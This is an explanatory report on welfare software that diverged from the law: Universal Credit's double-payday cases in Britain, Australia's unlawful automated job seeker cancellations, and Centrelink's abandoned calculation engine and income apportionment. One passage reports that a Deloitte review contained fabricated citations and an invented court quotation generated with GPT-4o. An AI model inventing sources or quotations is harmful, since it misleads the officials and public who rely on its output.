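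DWP said that correcting the awards by hand would take about an hour and a half per claimant, and that each correction would last only until the claimant changed jobs. For 85,000 claimants, that is 127,500 hours, or about 80 people working full time for a year. This would cost a substantial amount, but little compared with the billions DWP was already spending.

Lady Justice Rose was not persuaded that changing the software was impossible. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, so a program could recognise two similar wages near the end of an assessment period and move one to another period. DWP had also amended the regulations repeatedly since 2013 "without fatally upsetting the computer". When a minister worried in 2012 that people might manipulate their pay, officials said they were working on thresholds to flag unusual changes in earnings. All three judges found the refusal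 to act irrational.

HMRC already told employers who paid early because of a weekend or holiday to report the normal payday. If the mothers' employers had done so, the mothers whose salary was due on the last day of the month would have avoided the problem, although people due their pay on the last *working* day might not have. After the judgment, the campaign group medConfidential (2020) proposed correcting the data that HMRC sent to DWP so that the mistake could not arise. DWP could then have left most of its own system unchanged.

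### How the fix works

The court left the remedy to DWP, which amended the regulations later in 2020 so that staff could treat one of two monthly wages as belonging to a different period. At first staff did this by hand, and only if claimants noticed and reported the problem. CPAG found that DWP did not tell claimants this was possible. In August 2021, the software began to flag likely double payments for a case manager to correct. DWP had planned to automate the whole step, but in 25 percent of cases it was not straightforward to tell which wage belonged to which period.

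DWP told the court that an automated change was impossible, but 14 months after the judgment it had automated the detection of double wages. Still, the 25 percent suggests that its warnings about hidden complications had some basis.

CPAG believes the fix works for most people, but it was still receiving reports of failures in May 2023. One came from a woman who had already raised the problem with DWP several times. DWP investigated another failure and found that the software had not flagged the double payment as unusual because the claimant had received two wages in one assessment period before. This can happen several times a year to people paid at the end of the month, so the software was liable to miss those who most needed the fix. CPAG's cases stop in 2023, so they don't show whether DWP has since corrected this flaw.

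Past awards were a separate problem. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a claimant had to go to the Upper Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, to get four decisions from 2020 corrected. The judge set them aside as unlawful and told DWP to make them again. Two of the four predated the Johnson judgment.

### The claimant who was paid every four weeks

The new regulation helps only people with monthly wages. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a paid carer for her grandmother, at the national living wage of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. She was subject to the benefit cap, which limited her household's total benefits to £1,666.67 a month. DWP lifts the cap for people who earn at least the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the living wage. It converts that weekly amount to a monthly one by multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12,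 which gives £569.23. Four weeks of Pantellerisco's pay came to £525.44, so she was £43.79 short in 11 assessment periods out of 12, and the cap cost her about £490 a month.

The High Court followed the Johnson decision and ruled for Pantellerisco in July 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in October 2021. Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in Johnson, called the similarity between the cases superficial. Johnson herself had the kind of monthly salary the policy was designed for, and a weekend had merely pushed it into the wrong period. Pantellerisco's pay cycle did not match the month at all. To help her, DWP would have had to treat her as having received money that her employer had not yet paid, contrary to the principle of counting only actual receipts.

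The judges in both cases accepted that automatic calculation was a legitimate and important aim and gave it considerable weight, but it did not decide either case by itself. Johnson won because the court found as a fact that the software could handle an exception. In Pantellerisco, a DWP official warned that assumptions about future pay would be unreliable for people with several jobs or changing hours. Lord Justice Underhill acknowledged that the official had explained these concerns only in general terms, but thought they showed a real risk to the system. He saw the risk as coming from no longer using the pay people actually received, rather than from rewriting software.

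The two are hard to separate. He himself noted that ministers' insistence on actual receipts was linked to automation, because a computer can take the figures straight from employers' reports. A department that wants to keep an automated rule may therefore do better in court by defending the principle behind it than by citing the cost of new code.

DWP did not notice the effect on people like Pantellerisco when it designed the benefit, and only focused on it after CPAG complained. The court did not think this made the rule irrational. It hoped DWP would find a solution but would not order one. The department said it was considering a solution.

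### Other places where the software and the law differ

For its 2023 study, CPAG looked for similar problems across the whole of Universal Credit. It reviewed about 2,500 cases from its Early Warning System, which collects reports of problems with benefits, and interviewed 13 advisers and 28 claimants. According to a meeting note by the Bingham Centre (2024), a research institute for the rule of law, the researchers also made freedom of information requests. People report cases because something has gone wrong, so the study cannot show how common the errors are. Its best evidence is DWP's own emails and internal guidance, which show how the system works regardless of who reported a problem.

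The law adds an amount to the award for each eligible child in the household. The software makes staff verify all the children a parent has declared together, so a missing document for one child can hold up the money for all of them. One mother of four missed a message about a detail that made no difference to her award and lost about £1,500 a month for three months before an adviser resolved it. The Department for Work and Pensions told the Child Poverty Action Group in February 2023 that this was a "design issue rather than a policy or legal decision" and that its design team would have to prioritise it. Until it was fixed, parents were supposed to declare the children they had documents for first and add the others later, but staff did not reliably tell them this.

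**Early claims.** The law lets certain groups claim up to a month in advance, and DWP's guidance names prisoners and people leaving care. CPAG's *The top ten issues*, a summary of the study, reports that the software cannot accept an early claim and that some young care leavers lost money as a result.

Staff who close a claim can choose "failed to attend initial interview" from a menu of reasons. CPAG argues that this is not a lawful ground for refusal, because staff should first decide whether the evidence they already have is enough. In 2019, DWP refused about 9 percent of claims because the person had not booked an interview and another 2 percent because they had not attended one. Some of these people may have found work or lost interest, so 11 percent is an upper limit on wrongful refusals for these reasons. Still, when DWP stopped requiring in-person interviews during the pandemic, refusals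 for failing to book fell below 1 percent.

DWP has sometimes preferred a manual process even when a parliamentary committee asked for an automatic one. People moving from Employment and Support Allowance are entitled to keep their existing health assessment, but staff have to copy it over, and some claimants have lost money when staff did not do this. In May 2021 the government rejected the committee's recommendation to explore automating the step, saying that better manual procedures meant the vast majority of awards were right within the first month. According to CPAG's *Universal credit and access to justice* (2021), DWP had by then found practical solutions to some of the problems CPAG had raised, but the problems that seemed to need bigger software changes remained.

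Outsiders find such mismatches slowly because DWP has not published Universal Credit's source code, although under the government's own standards, public services are supposed to publish theirs. CPAG learned that the software ignored repeated double wages only because it complained about a particular case and DWP explained the failure by email. The code would not have revealed every error, since some come from employers' reports or from staff. But a programmer reading it could have spotted the rule about unusual payments before it cost anyone money.

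### Whether the software drove the policy

Griffiths's article draws on interviews with 90 claimants in 53 households, some of whom had cut their hours or left work because their awards were so hard to manage. Griffiths argues that the software now limits which reforms the government will consider, and uses the article's title to raise the question of whether Universal Credit is "a case of the digital tail wagging the policy dog". In 2020 a minister called changes to monthly assessment "not operationally deliverable", and Couling warned that anyone who tampered with the design would be unable to pay the millions of people who depended on it. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a legal commentary on Johnson, Meers likewise describes the double counting as an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design.

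The monthly assessment period, however, does not look like a policy that programmers imposed. Officials and ministers discussed it at workshops in 2011 and 2012, and Lord Freud defended it in the House of Lords. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 allowed them to average people's earnings, but they chose not to. DWP then wrote off about £40 million of early software and re-engineered the whole project in 2013, but kept the monthly period. Griffiths also shows that ministers wanted the benefit to resemble a salary to change how claimants behaved.

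It is less clear whether the policy was good, because the 75 percent figure describes workers in general. In Pantellerisco, the High Court found that about 13 percent of new claimants had been paid every four weeks in their last job and another 58 percent at other regular, non-monthly intervals. If those figures are right, a monthly assessment period suited most employees but not most future claimants.

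Ministers chose the monthly assessment period, but there is no sign that they chose the double counting of pay that affected Danielle Johnson. Lady Justice Rose found nothing to show that anyone had told them about early paydays, let alone that they had decided to ignore them. In January 2012 the responsible minister wanted to let people with monthly pay choose assessment periods that fitted their payday, which might have prevented much of the trouble, but DWP dropped the idea "after further work". The software became an obstacle later, once DWP had built the benefit around fixed dates and could cite the cost of changing them. Lock-in then kept the oversight in place along with the monthly policy.

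Ministers also had reasons to protect the system. About 3.7 million people applied for Universal Credit after the first pandemic lockdown in March 2020, and DWP paid more than nine in ten eligible claims in full and on time. Couling credited automation for this, but Griffiths points out that 10,000 staff and thousands of borrowed civil servants also worked on the claims, and that two other benefits with online applications coped as well. Automation had not ended overpayments, which came to 9.4 percent of Universal Credit awards in 2019/20, nearly as high as the rate in the worst year for tax credits.

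DWP's statements about what the software cannot do are weak evidence alone, because it said the same about double wages before it automated their detection. Paying people fairly on a four-week cycle may well be harder. But without the source code or an independent cost estimate, claimants and judges cannot easily tell whether DWP is unable to make a change or would rather avoid it.

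## Australia's job seeker penalties, where the law changed and the software did not

In April 2022 the Australian parliament let officials decide whether to cancel the benefit of someone who repeatedly missed appointments or failed to meet other requirements. The two agencies that penalise job seekers did not realise that their software had to change. It kept cancelling benefits automatically until July 2024, and 964 people unlawfully lost at least four weeks of income. British officials, by contrast, knew how Universal Credit's software treated early paydays and argued about the cost of changing it.

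### Demerits, zones and an automatic cancellation

Unemployed Australians usually have to meet what the government calls mutual obligations in return for their benefit, such as applying for a minimum number of jobs. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which replaced an earlier scheme for most job seekers. The framework was supposed to limit financial penalties to people who persistently broke the rules without a good reason.

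The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which belonged to a larger department until July 2022, is responsible for the policy and the software. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Outside contractors, called employment services providers, set the obligations of most job seekers and record when someone misses one.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a person moves through the framework's three zones. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A job seeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person about whether the requirements are suitable, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds that the person can meet the requirements, they enter the Penalty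 Zone. There, the first failure costs one week's benefit and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the benefit altogether and must wait four weeks before applying again.

For each failure in the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia official looked into whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or domestic violence. If the official accepted the excuse, the payment continued. Otherwise the official recorded the failure in DEWR's software. If it was the person's third failure, the software immediately cancelled the benefit and passed the cancellation to Services Australia's much older payment system. The official had no separate step to decide whether the person should lose the money.

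That was consistent with the law in 2018, under which the agency "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. Australian law also allows the Secretary, DEWR's most senior official, to use computer programs for social security decisions. Once an official had rejected the excuse, nothing was left to decide, so the designers could reasonably leave the rest to the software.

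### From "must" to "may"

On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". The table shows what this meant for someone's third failure in the Penalty Zone.

| Official's finding | Law before the amendment | Law after it | Software, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable excuse | Benefit continues | Benefit continues | Benefit continues |
| No reasonable excuse | Official must cancel | Official may cancel after considering the person's circumstances | Cancels as soon as the official records the failure |

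The government's explanatory memorandum to the bill stated that an official could decide against a penalty that would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". One example was a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. The new wording allowed an official to find that this person had no reasonable excuse and still not impose a penalty, but in the software the official could avoid the penalty only by accepting the excuse.

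DEWR had asked for the amendment but did not want to change the process. Officials were already restoring payments when they accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation, and DEWR wanted the law to support this practice. But it chose a word that gave officials much more freedom than the process did. The memorandum added to the confusion by describing a broad discretion while also indicating that no change of process was intended.

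On 23 April 2021, about a month before the bill reached parliament, Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was intended "to better legislatively support existing policies and processes, not to change them". It added that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view. Services Australia staff may have analysed the change and got it wrong, or they may have relied on DEWR's assurance.

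DEWR's policy team knew that the software cancelled benefits automatically and assumed that the department's lawyers knew this too. The lawyers understood that the new wording would not support automatic decisions and assumed that the policy team understood and wanted this. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had given no legal consideration to how the amendment would affect automated cancellations. The Ombudsman acknowledged that the bill was large and the timetable tight, but thought the breadth of the new power should have prompted the lawyers to ask how cancellations worked in practice.

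The agencies probably did not avoid the change to save staff time. The software made 985 unlawful cancellations in about 27 months, roughly 36 a month nationwide, and an official was already investigating each case. The amendment also covered the one-week and two-week penalties, which would have added work. But an official who has just asked someone by phone why they missed an appointment needs little extra time to consider whether four weeks without income is a sensible response. Correcting double wages by hand in Britain would have taken far more work.

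### Why the agencies' checks missed it

Neither agency's quality checks found the problem. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its business rules, its own written description of what the software should do. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested the software against the law. If nobody updates the business rules after an amendment, software that breaks the law passes every test. A replacement project that treats the old system's output as the right answer has the same weakness.

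Services Australia had a system meant to catch decisions without a legal basis. But the people using it believed the law allowed automatic cancellations, so they had no reason to flag them. The agency's agreement with DEWR required it to provide only "case studies" of penalties, when DEWR asked for them.

Welfare groups had warned about automation since the framework began, and repeated the warnings to the parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 bill. Parliament responded by also requiring the Secretary, in the same act, to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy in digital employment services. A draft included quality checks on how DEWR designed its automated processes. The Ombudsman thought these safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error, but DEWR never put them into force.

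DEWR said it had drafted the rules in 2022 and 2023 but put them on hold after the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to demand payment of unlawful welfare debts. The government was planning common rules on automated decisions in response to the commission, and the Secretary wanted DEWR's rules to be consistent with them. The Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have issued DEWR's rules and revised them later. The commission also did not report until July 2023, when the requirement was already more than a year old.

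### Ten months from the first warning to the pause

In September 2023, external lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on this and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, and the lawyers finalised their advice that September.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but he thought the March draft gave it enough reason to act. In his view, DEWR passed the risk to job seekers by continuing, instead of taking it on itself.

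Pausing the cancellations risked much less for the government than continuing them did for job seekers. If the cancellations were spread evenly, about 350 happened after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. Four weeks of benefit was about $1,430 at the lowest rate the Ombudsman quotes for 2025. If DEWR had paused and the lawyers had then found the cancellations lawful, the government would have paid roughly $50,000 a month that it could have withheld. A pause would also have removed the threat of a penalty, which is harder to value in dollars. For a job seeker, those four weeks of benefit were all or most of their income, and the benefit was already below the estimated poverty line.

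DEWR did not announce the pause. It informed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024 and mentioned possible errors the next day in a note to its published statistics. The Secretary gave a fuller public account in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

The figure of 964 covers only people whose benefit the software cancelled for persistent failures between April 2022 and July 2024. Reports of 9,642 people mistakenly include a footnote number in the figure. Another 45 people lost their benefit under a different rule, which applies when someone whose payment is suspended does not get back in touch within four weeks. The software had counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days less to respond. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, but the 45 happened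 after that.

Stopping was therefore harder than in Michigan, where the agency turned off one function. DEWR blamed the 45 cancellations on errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. More than a year later, staff were still holding back the cancellations by hand.

### What Deloitte found in the software

DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte, which also supplied Michigan's newest unemployment system, to review the software between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025, corrected 26 September) concludes that nobody could vouch for the software's decisions.

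Part of the review concerned three incidents that DEWR had called IT defects. They affected 1,326 people, and are separate from the missing discretion:

- **1,165 people** received wrong penalties, mostly because the software kept them in the Penalty Zone for too long.
- **88 people** entered the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements.
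- **73 people** received wrong penalties because of a new error that DEWR introduced while fixing the first problem.

Deloitte found that in the first two cases the code did what its designers had built it to do in 2018, but the designers had translated the policy incorrectly. The reviewers said this gave them more confidence in the software's technical stability and less in its rules. A programmer who checks whether the code runs as designed will therefore miss such errors.

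Deloitte and the Ombudsman disagree about when DEWR learned of the largest problem. According to Deloitte, it went undetected from 2018 until July 2023. The Ombudsman's timeline shows that DEWR's technical staff identified one error in April 2020 and another after a policy change that December. DEWR released the fixes in August and September 2023. If the Ombudsman is right, DEWR took more than three years to correct an error its own staff had found.

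The designers had included a rules engine, but staff often bypassed it by writing new rules directly into the program. Over time this left thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code, and DEWR had no complete record of which code carried out which part of the law. Deloitte thought the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget explained some of this, but not all. After only about seven years, the software had already become a legacy system.

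Deloitte also found no function that would let an official exercise discretion, and no sign that anyone had built one and later switched it off. Several parts of the law require an official to make an active decision before a penalty, so the mismatch between law and software went beyond the word that parliament changed in 2022. In its reply to the Ombudsman, DEWR acknowledged that neither the 2018 launch nor the 2022 changes had adequately translated the law into decisions and software.

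The reviewers advised DEWR to change the code only where strictly necessary, because each change could cause new errors. They also wanted DEWR to block the software from sending paused cancellations to Services Australia. DEWR therefore had to add a discretion to software that its own consultants thought unsafe to alter.

Deloitte did not recommend suspending the whole framework, which DEWR has a legal duty to operate. Deloitte noted that the software handled over 640,000 cases a month and that the known defects had affected only 1,326 people in five years. It put the detected error rate below 0.01 percent, compared with 5 to 6.5 percent for people processing data by hand.

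The comparison is weak. As a share of 640,000 people, 1,326 is about 0.2 percent. It falls below 0.01 percent only if every person is counted again each month, which makes over 38 million cases in five years, and most of those people faced no serious penalty in a given month. The share of penalties that were wrong would be a more useful figure. The 1,326 also leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations, all of which were errors because the software never allowed for the discretion that the law required.

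### The errors in Deloitte's own report

A researcher noticed that the version of Deloitte's full report published in 2025 cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). The revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. A press report in the AI Incident Database identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on DEWR's cloud account, and quotes Deloitte as saying it was used for "traceability and documentation gaps".

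In a letter to the Secretary that October, Deloitte (2025) apologised that the report had not met its quality standards and that staff had not followed the proper review process. The letter does not mention AI. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings, but it had to correct the full report again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

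The invented references were to academic and legal sources, while the findings about the software are based on code, internal documents and interviews. The most important finding is that officials had no way to exercise their discretion, and the Ombudsman independently found the same. The account of the hard-coded fixes depends more on Deloitte alone. Deloitte had only limited access to the older code and could not check live data. It had also used AI to fill gaps in traceability, which was one of the main things it was assessing. DEWR has accepted the general account, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the details if it published the code.

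### Compensation for a decision nobody made

In June 2025 DEWR began contacting the 964 people. It reviewed each file and offered compensation only if it concluded that an official using the discretion properly would have left the benefit in place. No official had considered that question at the time, so reviewers had to work out, up to three years later, what one would have decided.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) found this approach unfair. The cancellation was unlawful and left the person without money, whatever an official might have decided. People whom DEWR turned down could send more information, but they had to find evidence about their lives in 2022 or 2023 to make up for the agencies' mistake. The first letter omitted the date of the cancellation. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to claim those losses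 separately.

DEWR argued that the government's compensation scheme requires it to establish the actual harm in each case. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payment in 651 cases, about two thirds of the total, and 604 people had received $872,963.80 between them. The average payment was about $1,445, close to four weeks of benefit at the lowest 2025 rate, so most people probably got little more than the missing payments.

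The Ombudsman's staff watched interviews in which Services Australia officials had only minimal, generic notes from the provider about the job seeker's history. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia found that 51 percent of the people it assessed could not meet the requirements their provider had set. In about 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was information the person had not disclosed before. The outcome therefore depended heavily on whether people were willing to tell a stranger on the phone about problems such as an illness or a violent partner.

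The same weakness will affect future decisions, because a screen prompting an official to consider a person's circumstances does little good if nobody has recorded them. Deloitte also found that the software did not use the indicators of vulnerability that the agencies held. Of the people whose benefit the software unlawfully cancelled, 46 percent were First Nations people, compared with 16 percent of those using the providers' services, and 24 percent had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. These figures don't show which step caused the imbalance, which may have arisen much earlier, when providers set the requirements and gave out demerits.

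### The position in late 2026

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report. One was that both agencies should agree on who checks how a new law affects automated systems. DEWR's new Secretary, Duggan, says in an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, that they have since adopted a joint protocol on this. The protocol directly addresses the failure of 2021, although it would not have helped much if Services Australia had still accepted the answer that nothing would change.

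By then the pauses covered much more than the original cancellations. In March 2025 DEWR had also stopped the one-week and two-week penalties and the cancellations for people who lost a job through their own conduct. On 26 October 2026 it resumed two parts of the framework, so the software can again cancel the benefits of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. DEWR expects to resume the rest in early 2027.

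The power that parliament amended in 2022 is among those still paused. Duggan has promised to keep it paused until humans make the decisions where the law requires them to. He told a Senate committee that the work would take a long time because these parts are more complex, Shepparton News reported. If DEWR keeps to its schedule, putting a one-word amendment into practice will have taken nearly five years.

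Welfare groups opposed the restart. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations argue that DEWR has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions. The signatories sit on DEWR's advisory group for the framework. They also point out that the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause, under the rules that were about to return. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre responded with a guide to help people check what their providers tell them.

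The 964 people are few compared with those who lost payments for not getting back in touch. The Ombudsman cited, without endorsing, a Guardian analysis that found more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. DEWR is now using its records to identify the people most likely to qualify for compensation, and began inviting them to claim in October 2026. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) puts the number of invitations at more than 50,000. People can now also claim for non-financial harm, which meets one of the Ombudsman's criticisms, but they still have to apply.

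The Digital Protections Framework remains unfinished. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses at the end of October, four and a half years after parliament made the framework compulsory.

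## Australia's abandoned replacement for its welfare calculation system

The payment system that received those unlawful cancellations is built around a program from the 1980s, the Income Security Integrated System (ISIS). ISIS calculates how much people get from Centrelink, the part of Services Australia that pays benefits. Between 2019 and 2023 the government spent 191 million Australian dollars on a new calculation engine and then abandoned it. During the same years it emerged that Centrelink had unlawfully calculated many people's debts for decades. The new engine did not cause that error, but the agency was testing it by running it alongside the old one, and that test could not have exposed the error.

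### ISIS and the plan to switch it off

ISIS and the programs around it pay more than $110 billion a year to about 6 million people, according to a 2020 report by the Australian National Audit Office. Its builders wrote the benefit rules directly into the code instead of keeping them in a separate rules engine. Staff and claimants use newer screens, but these copy their results from ISIS.

In 2014 the agency told the government that it could not keep working this way. Even simple policy changes were slow and expensive, and the risk of wrong payments and outages was growing. The government approved a seven-year programme, estimated to cost $1.5 billion, to switch off ISIS by June 2022. It expected to save $312 million a year from the eighth year.

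The auditors found the old system in better shape than this suggests. The agency had finished 56 of 60 recent change projects on time, and it had no data to show whether changes to the older parts cost more than changes to the newer ones. A more serious risk was that few people fully understood ISIS. Its documentation had gaps going back to the 1980s, and the agency had lost some later documents when it changed its word processing software. The agency relied on experienced staff, who might leave. Delaying the replacement also meant continuing to pay roughly $98 million a year to maintain ISIS.

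The agency first looked for one product to replace all of ISIS, but ended the search without buying anything. It then split the work and made the calculations a separate project, the Entitlement Calculation Engine (ECE). By June 2020 it expected almost half of ISIS to remain in use after the programme ended. It had rated this kind of delay a critical risk in 2014, but lowered the rating in July 2017, after the plan for a single product had failed.

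### 12,500 rules and 784 claims

Infosys won the contract for the ECE in 2019 and built it on software from Pegasystems, an American supplier. The engine would keep the rules separate, so officials could also simulate a policy change before making it. By September 2021, Infosys had built more than 12,500 rules and run just over 52 customer scenarios through them, according to iTnews' *Infosys proves new Centrelink entitlements calculation engine works* (2021). The agency expected the ECE to calculate about half of Centrelink's spending by mid-2022.

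The new engine never came close to replacing ISIS. It went into production in October 2022 and from November ran in "shadow mode", calculating age pension claims in parallel with ISIS. By 22 June 2023 it had processed 784 claims, or about 100 a month, according to iTnews' *Centrelink's scrapped $191m ECE had processed just 784 claims* (2023). The responsible minister, Bill Shorten, announced the write-off that July. iTnews' *Gov writes off Centrelink calculation engine project after $191m spent* quotes him as saying the government had "nothing to show for it".

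The most useful evidence about why the Pegasystems engine was slow comes from a trial of a competitor's software. About two years into the project, the agency tested software from SecureFast, a small Australian supplier. According to InnovationAus' *Millions spent on dud welfare calculator despite local option*, it calculated payments accurately in "highly complex real-world customer scenarios", and faster than the Pegasystems engine could. If so, the rules were not too complicated for modern software, and the slowness came from the Pegasystems product or from how Infosys had used it. But the trial covered only selected cases, so SecureFast never had to show that its software could handle the rules nobody remembers, which a complete engine must also apply.

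The agency's management looks worse. The 2021 review was meant to show that the engine could run at scale, but it was not done in live conditions, and its 52 scenarios cannot have tested much of a set of 12,500 rules. The agency had also planned to define the detailed rules while Infosys was building the engine. It began its own review of the design only shortly before Christmas 2022, when the engine was already in production and the SecureFast trial was over. The ECE may well have failed because it calculated too slowly, but the agency could have discovered that problem for much less than $191 million.

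### What a parallel run can show

Comparing a new engine with the old one is a sensible precaution when millions of people depend on the result. It catches missing rules and coding mistakes, and prevents payments from changing unexpectedly on the day of the switch. The agency also had little else to compare the ECE with, because it had no complete description of ISIS. It decided that analysing the ISIS source code automatically was the most practical way to find all the rules, and made this part of the ECE contract. Both the rules for the new engine and the answers for checking them therefore came from ISIS.

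This test would miss any mistake that the programmers copied from ISIS and would flag corrections as faults. Suppose ISIS wrongly counted refunded bus fares as wages, and a programmer read the statute and left them out. The two results would differ, and the easiest way to clear the fault would be to put the mistake back. To check whether a payment is lawful, the agency would need answers from another source, such as sample cases that lawyers had worked out from the statute.

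Its routine checks probably had the same limitation. For 2018–19, Services Australia reported that 98.3 percent of Centrelink payments were free of administrative and processing errors. It was still using an unlawful method to assess some people's wages that year, but a checker following the agency's guidance would have had no reason to mark the result as wrong.

### Spreading wages across fortnights

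Centrelink pays most benefits by the fortnight and reduces them as wages rise. Until December 2020, the law required it to count wages in the fortnight when a person "first earned, derived or received" them, which for casual employees normally meant the fortnight when they did the work. Many payslips covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked. In these cases, the agency divided the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered, a practice called income apportionment.

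Apportionment used real payslips, which usually covered a week to a month, whereas Robodebt averaged a whole year's income from tax records. *Lessons in lawfulness*, a statement by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (Anderson, 2023), explains that the law allowed spreading a payslip's income across fortnights only for people with regular hours and pay. In its example, a casual worker with a payslip for $1,400 earned $1,120 in one Centrelink fortnight and $280 in the next, but apportionment counts $700 in each.

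Whether this matters depends on how the benefit falls as wages rise. The table uses an invented benefit of $550 a fortnight, which falls by 60 cents for every dollar of fortnightly wages above $150. It shows the total benefit over two fortnights for Anderson's worker and for someone who earned $600 entirely in the first fortnight. Both get their wages in the second fortnight and have no other income.

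| Wages earned | Counted when earned | Spread evenly | Counted when received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,120, then $280 | $472 | $440 | $550 |
| $600, then nothing | $830 | $920 | $830 |

If Centrelink had originally paid both people correctly, a later review that spread their wages would charge the first person with a false debt of $32. The second person would appear to have been underpaid by $90, which could hide part of a real debt. In *Miscalculation*, a briefing from Australia's Parliamentary Library, Klapdor works through a similar case using the actual rates from March 2020 and gets a false debt of $62.70.

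### Policy, software and missing records

Apportionment seems to have started as a policy. Klapdor reports that officials dated it to at least 1991 but could not determine when or why it began. Its apparent purpose was to stop people from deferring pay to a later fortnight, according to the department's written guide, which the law lecturers Rudge and O'Donovan cite in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (2026). Anderson accepted that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law.

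There is less evidence about the software. Rudge and O'Donovan say in a footnote that the department's software tools had applied apportionment since 2003, when Parliament added a section on daily income, but they don't say whether ISIS did. Staff used a separate tool, MultiCal, for debts that the main system could not calculate. The instructions in Services Australia's *Using the MultiCal debt calculator* do not mention apportionment. Internal documents on Right to Know, a website for freedom of information requests, show that staff later used MultiCal to recalculate affected debts by the date of payment. So the result, at least in MultiCal, seems to have depended on how staff entered the wages.

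Services Australia now describes the practice as a last resort. According to its *Information about income apportionment*, the agency needed to spread wages only when the payslip did not show the days worked and it had no other information. But Rudge and O'Donovan point to an official sample in which the agency had spread wages in 399 of 420 recalculated debts, whether or not the person had reported earnings accurately. The agency seems to have spread wages by default rather than judging each case, although the default could have come from the guide, the software or both.

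The error is hard to trace because the agency's records do not show which debts involved apportionment, so someone has to open each file to find out. According to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025), about 5.5 million debts might be affected. About 3 million people owe these debts, which total $4.4 billion and are 19 years old on average.

Senator Rex Patrick questioned the practice at a hearing in October 2020, and a tribunal ordered the agency to recalculate two debts in February 2021. By then, an unrelated reform had ended the practice for future payments. Since 7 December 2020, Centrelink has counted wages when the employer pays them, as Universal Credit does. Centrelink therefore no longer needs to know when someone worked, but the same approach caused the trouble with double paydays in Britain.

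The agency took much longer to stop the harm from old debts. It paused reviews of affected debts in mid-2021, so people who disputed a debt had to wait, but it did not pause recovery until October 2023. Anderson (2023), in *Accountability in Action*, criticised the agencies for still not knowing, after three years, how many people were affected. He suggested they consider waiving debts on a large scale.

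### Changing the law to fit the calculations

The department decided against both a general waiver and a recalculation. A waiver would have meant refunding about $4 billion, much of it to people who had been overpaid. Recalculating a debt takes between 7.5 and 30 hours. A sample suggested that 63 percent of the 5.5 million debts were affected, so even at 7.5 hours each, the work would occupy about 16,000 people for a year.

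The agency managed to recalculate 409 debts from its sample. Of these, 126 rose and 272 fell, including 29 that disappeared entirely. The median change was less than $100. The department took this as evidence that the error was small and went both ways. But the recalculations usually counted wages when people received them, because the agency did not ask employers or banks when the wages were earned. The comparison is therefore between two substitutes for the missing facts, and the table above shows that both can be wrong. In *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), the Office of Impact Analysis rated the department's analysis "adequate" but wanted more detailed figures for costs and benefits.

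Parliament chose to make the old calculations lawful. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025), a decision counts as never having been invalid merely because it used apportionment. The Act does not extend this to Robodebt's averaging. It also sets out how officials must treat wages from before 7 December 2020 in any new decision:

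1. If they know in which fortnight the person earned the money, they count it there.
2. If they know only the period the pay covers, they spread it evenly over that period.
3. If they know neither, they count it when the person received it.

The second step makes the unlawful practice a legal requirement. Parliament changed the law to match what the agency had already done, whereas with the job seeker penalties it changed the law and the software stayed the same.

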